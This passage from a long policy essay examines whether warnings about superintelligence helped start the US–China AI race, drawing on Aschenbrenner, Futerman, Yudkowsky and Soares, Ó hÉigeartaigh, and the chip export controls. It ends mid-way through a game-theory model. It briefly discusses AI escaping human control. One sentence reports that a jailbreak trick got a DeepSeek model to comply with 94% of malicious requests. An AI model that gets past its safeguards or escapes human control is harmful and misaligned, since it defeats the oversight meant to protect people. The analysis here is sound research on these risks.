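A good test would compare how the same rivals responded to different dangers. The treaty banning biological weapons comes close, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it during the Cold War after failing to agree on atomic energy in 1946. But biological weapons were less useful to them than the bomb, which may explain more than the stories told about either danger. The reasoning also becomes circular if a historian decides which story prevailed by looking at whether states acted, then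 uses that story to explain why they acted.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a secure lead

Futerman was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published a month earlier, in June 2024. Aschenbrenner tells the national story that Sears thought very harmful, but he presents it as a plan for keeping everyone alive.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the military power that superintelligence could give a state. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares it to the American coalition's lead in military technology over Iraq in 1991, which he estimates at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated researchers could open a similar gap within a year or so, and that the leader might even be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, including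 its submarines.

He also thinks that keeping quiet would not keep China out of the race, because the leaps in capability that he expected to alert Washington would alert Beijing too. China could already make adequate chips, and over a decade it had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal whatever else it needed because American companies guarded their secrets badly.

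If China will compete anyway, the size of the American lead determines how much care anyone can take. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, and expects the results to be hard to control. With a two-month lead, the United States would have to rush through this period, but with two years it could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and still be first.

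He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that it might never recover from falling a few months behind, so it would be too tempted to cheat. He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more, whereas a state that cheated on a superintelligence ban would gain a decisive advantage.

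So he wants to negotiate later, once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then promise to share the peaceful benefits and not to interfere in other countries' affairs. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. His model is the bargain in which states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear power.

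This last step is the least convincing. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable the leader's data centres before the lead becomes irreversible. A rival that saw itself losing might attack instead of negotiating. To negotiate, it would also have to trust the leader's promise of non-interference, which nobody could enforce any longer.

In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, he says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive": the American government will take charge of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone recommends. He recalls early 2020, when officials dismissed Covid until it was close and then, within weeks, spent more than a tenth of national income. But he also says the open question is when the government will notice, and that earlier would be better. If the date is open, an essay urging the government to pay attention could lead it to take charge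 sooner.

### Did he describe a race or help to start one?

Futerman calls Aschenbrenner's essay "performative" because describing a race as inevitable makes one more likely. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Those counts are weak evidence that the essay treats AI as a contest between nations, but Aschenbrenner also wrote that "the United States must win", which is hard to read any other way.

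Aschenbrenner expected AGI to need computing clusters costing up to a trillion dollars. Futerman thought that only a government that believed its survival was at stake might pay for them. If nobody persuaded governments that it was, AGI would arrive later and states could pause more easily, because they would only be giving up an expense they had never wanted. Private investors have since weakened this argument by spending enormous sums on AI without any national emergency.

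He also doubts that a government would ever use its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb effort failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. The people running an AI project would have won their money and authority by describing a race. To slow down for safety, they would have to announce that the race was no longer urgent, just when victory seemed near. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose whole case for a lead depends on someone being willing to give it up for safety.

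Futerman uses Aschenbrenner's claim about the power of superintelligence to argue for treaties. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, every nuclear state has a reason to stop its rivals from getting it, by force if necessary. A race that ends in war is not worth entering, so states might prefer that nobody build it. They might also find it easier to agree before anyone has it. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union was unwilling to forgo a bomb that the United States already had.

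Stephen Clare objected that Futerman's essay treated a choice between two policies as a choice between two stories. Aschenbrenner had rejected a treaty because he thought it would be unstable, and Clare said a critic had to show that this reason was wrong. Futerman admitted that he had missed the paragraph giving that reason, but replied that an agreement might well be stable for states that mainly want security, not dominance. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation, but said Futerman still had to show that cooperation was safer overall, since it might carry risks such as lasting authoritarian rule.

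Another reader, Charlie Harrison, questioned whether rhetoric was decisive. He thought military and economic incentives could do as much as any essay, or more, to make AGI a security issue. Officials would see those incentives in budgets and intelligence reports even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing.

Some evidence suggests that the essay changed minds. A third reader wrote that it had moved them firmly towards the national security view, and that Futerman had left them "a little chastened". That is one person, already interested enough to read two long essays. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could secure a superintelligence programme, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. If so, he spread and reframed an idea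 that others already had.

However, Washington has not done what Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's forecasts and found the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the ones about politics. The American government loosened export controls and companies made commercial deals abroad, whereas a government that had adopted Aschenbrenner's view would have locked the technology down. So far his essay has neither described American policy very well nor done much to bring about the policy it predicted, though he may still turn out to be right, since his deadline for the government project has not passed.

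The contrast between the nation and humanity is also less sharp in practice than Futerman makes it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy by RAND, a research organization that advises the American government. The strategy's stated purpose is both to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage" and to ensure that humanity survives. RAND wants to modernize the national security agencies and to develop technology for verifying international agreements. That technology would help a later president who wanted a treaty. Sears's theory would predict trouble if the two aims conflicted, because a government that pursues both can still drop the one it values less.

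### Why agreement comes late

A warning that frames the danger perfectly might still fail because its audience does not yet believe it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Matthew Rendall, 2026) adds this point and one other to Sears's theory, drawing both from the history of the atomic bomb.

When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had arranged their defences around the weapon and could not easily give it up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control while people know least about the harm it will do, and by the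 time they know more, they depend on it.

A state can depend on a weapon for more than military planning. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that nuclear powers resist disarmament partly because they need "ontological security", a stable sense of what they are.

AI seems to be at the stage where experts still disagree about the danger, although companies and armies already use it widely. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, calls Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). A president who wants a reason to ignore the warnings can get one from qualified people. Rendall's point suggests that better framing won't end this disagreement. Ending it might take an accident, and by then governments may have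 built AI into everything they do.

Rendall's other addition concerns catastrophes that are unlikely in any given year. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, but would lead to a far worse war if deterrence ever failed. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% a year. A president serving four years runs a risk of about 4% and enjoys the benefits of deterrence throughout. Over a century, the risk is about 63%. Each government can reasonably expect to leave office before the disaster, so each leaves the problem to the next. In an earlier article, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall argued that this makes deterrence unfair to future generations even if it works well for the present one.

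Voters do little to correct this. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They thought it was distant or that they could do nothing about it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find a similar habit among policy makers, who tend to "eternalize" threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

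This applies less clearly to superintelligence. The people most worried about it expect a single transition within years, not a small yearly risk over centuries, and they think that transition will either go well or kill everyone. Rendall replies that making AI safe may be a long and messy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and that success may not last. The danger in each period could then look small even if the total was large.

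### A race with no prize

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everybody, regardless of where its makers lived or what they intended. They want an international ban, and they think governments could support one out of self-interest, because leaders gain nothing by building superintelligence first if they expect it to kill them too.

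In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. People could sign it without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, as long as they thought nobody could yet rule that out.

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had reached local newspapers. The Bangor Daily News ran *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026), and Santomauro (2026) made the case to readers in Nevada in *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses*, which begins with lessons from the submarine force. A writer with that background may reach people who distrust AI researchers.

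The argument gives a government a strong reason to want an agreement and a much weaker reason to stop alone. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, whoever builds it. If a rival is certain to go ahead, stopping leaves the 20% unchanged and gives the rival the advantage in the other 80% of cases. She will stop only if that persuades the rival to stop too, or at least slows it down. Even if she puts the risk at 100%, stopping saves nobody while the rival continues. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since they ask for a ban that covers everyone, but it means that more than one government has to believe the warning.

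Some people believe the warning and still want to win the race. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, admits that existential risks "remain for any winner" but still argues that the "Free World" should win and avert those risks as well. Elon Musk is an earlier example. As Goertzel tells it, Musk set out to build AGI himself after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed him about a danger to all humanity, not about America losing to China.

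Rendall quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's own explanation of why people might keep going. They imagine AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes a company five times richer, except the top one, which blows up and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Even if there may be nothing to win at the end of the race, a state that stops early gives up large gains along the way while its rivals collect them. To restrain states, a warning has to persuade them that the next rung could be the last, or they need an agreement to stop at a rung they can all see.

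### Can a warning leave out the power?

A warning gives states something to race for only if the people who have the AI would also have its power. Critics such as Landau-Taylor would say that naming a danger to everyone doesn't help, because nobody can describe AI as deadly without also describing it as powerful. But Yudkowsky and Soares say, without contradiction, that superintelligence would have enormous power and that its builders would control none of it. That gives states no reason to want superintelligence.

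One way to avoid advertising AI's power is to deny it. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to make superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible, and warns that trying to build them can still do damage. If governments believed him, they would see no decisive advantage to race for, but also no extinction to prevent. They would lose the main reason for a treaty and keep only reasons for ordinary regulation. Officials who can watch current models do expert work are also becoming harder to convince.

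In September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Stefan Bauschard points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei warned there both that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and that AI might escape human control. Bauschard calls this a contradiction. He asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

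The two claims can both be true if there is a period when AI is strong enough to win wars and still obeys orders. A model that finds flaws in enemy computer networks could be useful to an army years before any model could escape from its makers. During that period, an official under pressure will find it easier to act on the power claim, because the state can have the power now and the danger may come later. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, expected something like this in 2021, when he contrasted a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame and worried that people would overrate competition by default.

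How a listener weighs the two claims depends heavily on how hard they think AI will be to control. Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky both expect superintelligence to be immensely powerful and think it could go badly wrong. Aschenbrenner hopes that a delay of some months at the right moment might be enough to make it safe, so he wants a lead long enough to allow that delay. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is close to knowing how to make it safe, so no lead a country could plausibly have would help. A president who agrees with Aschenbrenner about how hard AI will be to control can sincerely want to protect humanity and still order his country to go faster.

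## The case that companies and strategists sold the race to Washington

Some critics of the race think people who warn of catastrophe get too much of the blame for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the contest between the United States and China to reach AGI is mostly a story that American companies promoted and officials came to treat as fact. He fears it could come true because people act on it.

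He takes the danger seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that China isn't trying to get there first. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote that the race to AGI was real but was "being run between U.S. companies", which used the prospect of Chinese AGI as an excuse.

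So he claims both that American companies spread the race argument for their own purposes and that China is not racing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could exaggerate about a rival for profit even if that rival really was racing.

### What each speaker wanted

Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied the argument's history with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits the news site Transformer. They released their paper, *When the chips are down*, in April 2026, and Liu drew on it for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The paper traces what companies, investors and strategists had said about China since 2017 and what policies or contracts each was seeking. This method can reveal a motive, but it is less able to show that lobbying had an effect, because a company may lobby for something it would have got anyway.

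The history starts with a real Chinese document. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS told readers of The Atlantic, in a sponsored article, that America faced a contest at least as important as the space race. Others soon found uses for the comparison, and Liu gives these examples:

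| When | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Restricted American firms would fall behind Chinese ones | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt | America was not prepared for China's progress | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
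| Early 2020s | The defence software firms Palantir and Scale AI | China was outspending America, and the side that adopted AI fastest would win wars | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, a campaign group that Meta funds | Differing state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state laws on AI |
| 2025 | The chipmaker Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls |

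Some of these speakers profited. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who told Washington in an essay that the free world's survival was at stake, soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Profit doesn't prove that he or the others were insincere, since anyone who believed in the race would probably have made the same investments.

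The most cynical example comes from OpenAI. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* summarizes a New Yorker investigation. The magazine reported that, from 2017, Sam Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded that Altman was using it "as a sales pitch".

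That year his colleague Greg Brockman also suggested playing governments off against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to resign.

If these reports are accurate, people at OpenAI understood that a company could profit by starting a race between states. But neither scheme worked. The official who checked Altman's story did not believe it, and OpenAI got its billions from Microsoft instead.

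### The campaign against SB 1047

Lobbyists also cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In an August letter to Wiener, the firm said the bill would weaken America's position as the world's technology leader (a16z, 2024).

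OpenAI joined in on 21 August, when its strategy chief argued that only federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In its letter, the company also argued that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, leaving national security policy more fragmented. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of his bill.

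Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The China argument may have contributed to the veto, but opponents had many other arguments. Fortune (2024) reported complaints that the wording was vague, that developers might be liable for what customers did with their models, and that small companies would suffer. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models.

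The warning was weak as an argument about the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American lead in computing power at about ten to one and estimates that the main safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. Even if the true effect were several times larger, a testing requirement could hardly have given China the lead.

### A customer who had already decided

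In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy, and it cited China in support of almost everything it asked for. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI said China would benefit because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies. It therefore asked for federal protection from laws like SB 1047 in return for voluntary cooperation. It also asked for a right to train models on copyrighted work, arguing that Chinese developers probably had the same data already. Publishers were suing OpenAI over such training. OpenAI cited China again in its proposals on data centres and government use of AI.

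But the submission opens by quoting an order that President Trump had signed seven weeks earlier, which made American "global dominance" in AI official policy. OpenAI was repeating what the White House had already told companies it wanted. Anthropic seems to have adjusted its message too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *OpenAI #11*, accused OpenAI of jingoism, but he was also unhappy with how far Anthropic's submission had sidelined existential risk. In this exchange, at least, the White House influenced the companies as much as they influenced it.

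Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. This tactic only works on people already worried about China. Werner (2024) says in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that competition with China is practically the only argument that still gets both parties to commit government resources. Companies would have had good reason to make that argument whether or not they believed it.

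The dates also suggest that the rivalry came first. Tarun Chhabra, who advised President Biden on technology, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the first Trump administration started it with measures against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. Those measures had nothing to do with AGI. Companies probably had less influence over whether Washington feared China than over how it responded, such as which contracts it signed and which regulations it dropped.

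Policy since 2022 supports this reading, because officials have used the race to justify opposite decisions. Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China to win the race. In December 2025 Trump approved the sale to China of one of Nvidia's better chips, the H200, and his AI adviser David Sacks says winning means having the world run on American technology. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration still talks about a race. In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially". The programme's host said officials often use this framing to explain why they want more energy production and less regulation.

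If the same premise can justify both selling chips to China and withholding them, something else must be deciding the policy, possibly officials' beliefs about AGI. A Brookings article argues that the case for strict chip controls depends on superintelligence being close. The article also said that AI progress had plateaued, which events in 2026 disproved, but its first point helps explain why Biden's officials and Trump's drew different conclusions from the same rivalry.

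### Risk researchers in the Biden administration

The export controls of October 2022 are the hardest part of this history to blame on companies seeking sales. They cut China off from the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them, so American chipmakers lost a large market.

Liu cites a WIRED report that traced the key work to a few people whose careers had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at Schmidt's commission. The others were Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy, the Effective Altruist foundation that had backed OpenAI, funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices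 and federal agencies.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to blame the race on companies and strategists and not on the people who warned of catastrophe. It also complicates the critics' position. Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, so the same donor has funded both the officials' old think tank and journalism that attacks the thinking behind their policy.

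The jobs and grants are on record, but much less is known about how these officials reasoned. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says the CHIPS Act, which subsidized American chip factories, was "not an AGI-focused policy at all" but about supply chains. He distinguishes it from the export controls, and says he is proud that the administration took some of its biggest steps before ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI. His remarks suggest he saw the controls as AI policy from the start, though not necessarily as a way to reach AGI first.

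TIME reported that some officials thought the first superpower to build AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. But it added that signs of China catching up "only underlined what they had been arguing for years", and that Biden was intensifying a policy from Trump's first term. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are also cautious, writing that the aim of leading on AGI "reportedly" motivated the controls "in part".

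The claim that research on human extinction led Matheny to support the controls is an inference from his career. He had also run the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, where Chinese technology would have concerned him anyway. And someone afraid of AI could favour the controls without wanting a race, because American companies are under less pressure to rush if China has fewer chips.

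The risk researchers' ideas may have mattered more after the first controls than before them. According to Liu, it became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to believe that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed sudden arrival and lasting dominance at length in *Superintelligence* eight years earlier, as part of a warning. Officials who had thought of chips as one part of a trade and technology dispute could now see them as the means to permanent supremacy. This is the best evidence in the Washington record that warnings changed how officials saw an issue. But the first controls came a month before ChatGPT, so beliefs that spread afterwards can explain only how the policy later developed.

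### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is prominent both for warning about AI and for advocating an American lead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a RAND draft. A group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. They would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined and confront those that refused with far superior military power. Amadori and colleagues quote him as hoping for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

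They point out that people who propose such a coalition don't confidently predict it will win. The proposers treat China as a serious contender, so their plans read as steps democracies must take to improve their chances. Doubt about who is ahead therefore makes the proposal more urgent.

Liu writes that Biden's approach to chips reflected Anthropic's worldview, but that resemblance doesn't show influence. The essay can't have prompted the first chip controls, because it came out two years after them and three months before Biden left office. It could have given later officials and commentators a grander purpose for a policy already in place.

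Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Like Aschenbrenner, he also thinks that a lead gives developers more time to work on safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that tighter controls could give America and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months, and warns that governments in a close race would be reluctant to regulate AI. According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects.

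Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, since one country could have the best model while the other has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He also doubts that a lead would calm anyone in Beijing, where an overwhelming American advantage "could look like a closing window".

Anthropic says the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line. But it expects people to look back on 2026 as America's chance to break away, and warns that the opportunity may not last. A reader in the White House could easily take that as a reason to hurry.

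### What China is trying to build

China's 2017 plan, which started the alarm, aimed at leadership in AI, a broad field that includes everything from face recognition to factory robots. OpenAI's submission mentions China's 2030 goal and America's approach to AGI in the same sentence, so a hurried reader might think the two countries had the same goal.

China's most detailed national blueprint, the AI+ initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Liu. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. But the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads this as cautious and uncommitted. She also notes that the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide application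 more than a superhuman mind. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

American AI companies also appear to have far more money and computing power than Chinese ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that openly wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion by the time Liu wrote, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

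However, these figures can't show what China wants, because American controls limit what it can buy. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a chip shortage is one of the main things holding them back. A state that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the hardware might spend just as little.

China's use of the chips it can get is better evidence. A government racing to build AGI would probably pool its scarce computing power in one or two projects, and Liu found no concerted move to do so. It would also probably buy every good foreign chip on offer. But when Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. That decision makes much more sense if Beijing wants a strong industry in ten years than if it thinks the contest will be over in two.

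The opposing case is that China is pursuing AGI as well as practical uses. Researchers at CSET argue that the state supports several routes at once: large language models, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI, and some have begun trying to combine it with practical applications across a city. If this is right, Americans who look only for giant data centres could miss China's AGI effort, and a plan to put robots in factories might also be a plan to develop AGI.

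This is a good reason not to say that China has no interest in AGI, but it is weaker evidence of a race. A government that funds many approaches, some of them far from ready, looks more like it is keeping its options open than trying to build AGI first. Company ambitions don't settle the question either. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but so do their American counterparts, and nobody takes the Americans' talk as proof of a government programme.

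Chinese interest in the most powerful systems seems to be growing. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for international governance that called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. After Anthropic revealed its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that his country was still sharpening swords while the other side had a machine gun. In the following weeks, the Chinese and US governments were reported to be considering official talks on AI. These signs don't yet show whether China will pursue superintelligence, since a government that takes it seriously might either try to build it or seek an agreement against it. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

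A listener can also accept the race argument because the rival seems careless, even if it isn't hurrying. Some evidence supports Anthropic on this point. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke answer that Beijing has been working on a national AI law, has set up a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, and wants to cooperate on serious risks. Both accounts can be true, because a government may intend to impose stricter standards than its companies currently meet.

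### How close the Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are now very good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. President Trump had put the American lead at about a year. The true gap may be longer than three months because American companies hold back some of their strongest models. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

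A country can stay close behind the leader without a national project, because it doesn't have to make all of the leader's discoveries itself. China's closeness to the United States therefore doesn't prove that it is racing. Chinese laboratories have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has accused three of them of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation is only part of the explanation. Chinese engineers have also found ways to get more from each chip, for example by building models that use only part of their network at a time or that calculate with less precise numbers.

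They have ordinary business reasons to do so. A company that gives its model away and charges for related services needs a model people want, and a government that hopes to put AI in every factory needs good models too. Beijing's policy of spreading AI through the economy would therefore lead to systems near the frontier even if nobody in the leadership had thought about superintelligence.

The signs of a state project would be a special budget, state control over the country's chips, and work that continued without any prospect of sales. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment of that kind. A secret programme is possible, but the chips and electricity that a large one needs would be hard to hide.

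The small gap still matters because, if Chinese leaders changed their minds next year, their engineers would already know most of what the Americans know, though they would be badly short of chips. An American official could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China's present aims and still worry about its future ones.

### What American alarm changed in China

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Werner described how one might work. If Chinese leaders believed American companies' claims that the leader in AI would rule everyone else, they would have to catch up or stop the United States from gaining that power, perhaps by moving against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Americans would then cite China's response as proof that they had been right to hurry.

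The US controls of 2022 set off tit-for-tat retaliation, in which Beijing restricted American access to critical minerals and rare earths (The Wire China, 2025). Among China's responses, Werner lists limits on gallium and germanium (both used in semiconductors), new support for Chinese chipmaking tools, and a $47.5 billion investment fund for the chip industry in May 2024.

It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. The fund was the third of its kind in a decade, and China had launched its drive for self-sufficiency years before 2022. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports some analysts' view that earlier technology restrictions sped up Chinese progress by forcing the country to rely on itself, but concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without them. Anthropic replies that there is little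 evidence China's efforts will threaten the American lead in chips. The controls may well have made China more determined to make its own chips but not much better at making them.

These were all responses to trade restrictions, and most concerned hardware. There is much less evidence that American talk about AGI changed what China wants from AI. Liu's best example is a small one. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told her side of the room that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. A paper from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise warns that defining the relationship as a race will "reinforce division and mistrust".

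Since Werner wrote in August 2024, Chinese leaders have heard two more years of increasingly loud American claims that whoever wins AI wins everything. They have not obviously responded by racing for AGI. That counts against the prophecy so far, and against the broader idea that telling a government about decisive power is enough to make it race. But China was short of chips throughout, so its leaders may have believed the claims and been unable to act on them.

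## The case that states would race whatever was said

China's muted response to American talk about AGI would not surprise realists, who explain what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another, and give little weight to speeches and essays. No world government protects a state from its rivals, so each has to protect itself. This leads to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Even if a rival has good intentions now, its next leader may not. If a technology makes armies stronger or economies richer, a state that decides not to pursue it has to trust the states that do.

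On this view, governments did not need to be persuaded to want AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. The same models can write software and find security holes in computer networks. Finance ministers and generals would both want them, and both would worry about a rival having better ones. Warnings about superintelligence might only give officials a grander way to describe a competition they would have joined anyway.

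This explains competition over existing AI much better than it explains a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that states would race for superintelligence only if they knew what it could do for them. They would have to expect a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and they would have to think that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. A government can't learn either by testing today's models, so it has to rely on a forecast. A realist who says that states will race for superintelligence whatever they hear is therefore assuming that somebody has already told them what it could do.

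That assumption is becoming easier to grant now that officials can watch models do expert work and make the forecast themselves.

### A race between two states

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when distrust is enough to cause a race. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for real AI.

Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. A state gains V if it wins and loses L if its rival wins. Racing can cause a disaster, in which case each state loses C, no matter who caused it. The chance of disaster is p if both race and q if only one does. If both race and there is no disaster, each wins half the time. If both hold back, each gets 0.

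Suppose the rival is holding back. A state that also holds back gets 0. A state that races wins unless there is a disaster, so on average it gets (1 − q)V − qC. Racing is better if this is more than 0, which means:

(1 − q)V > qC

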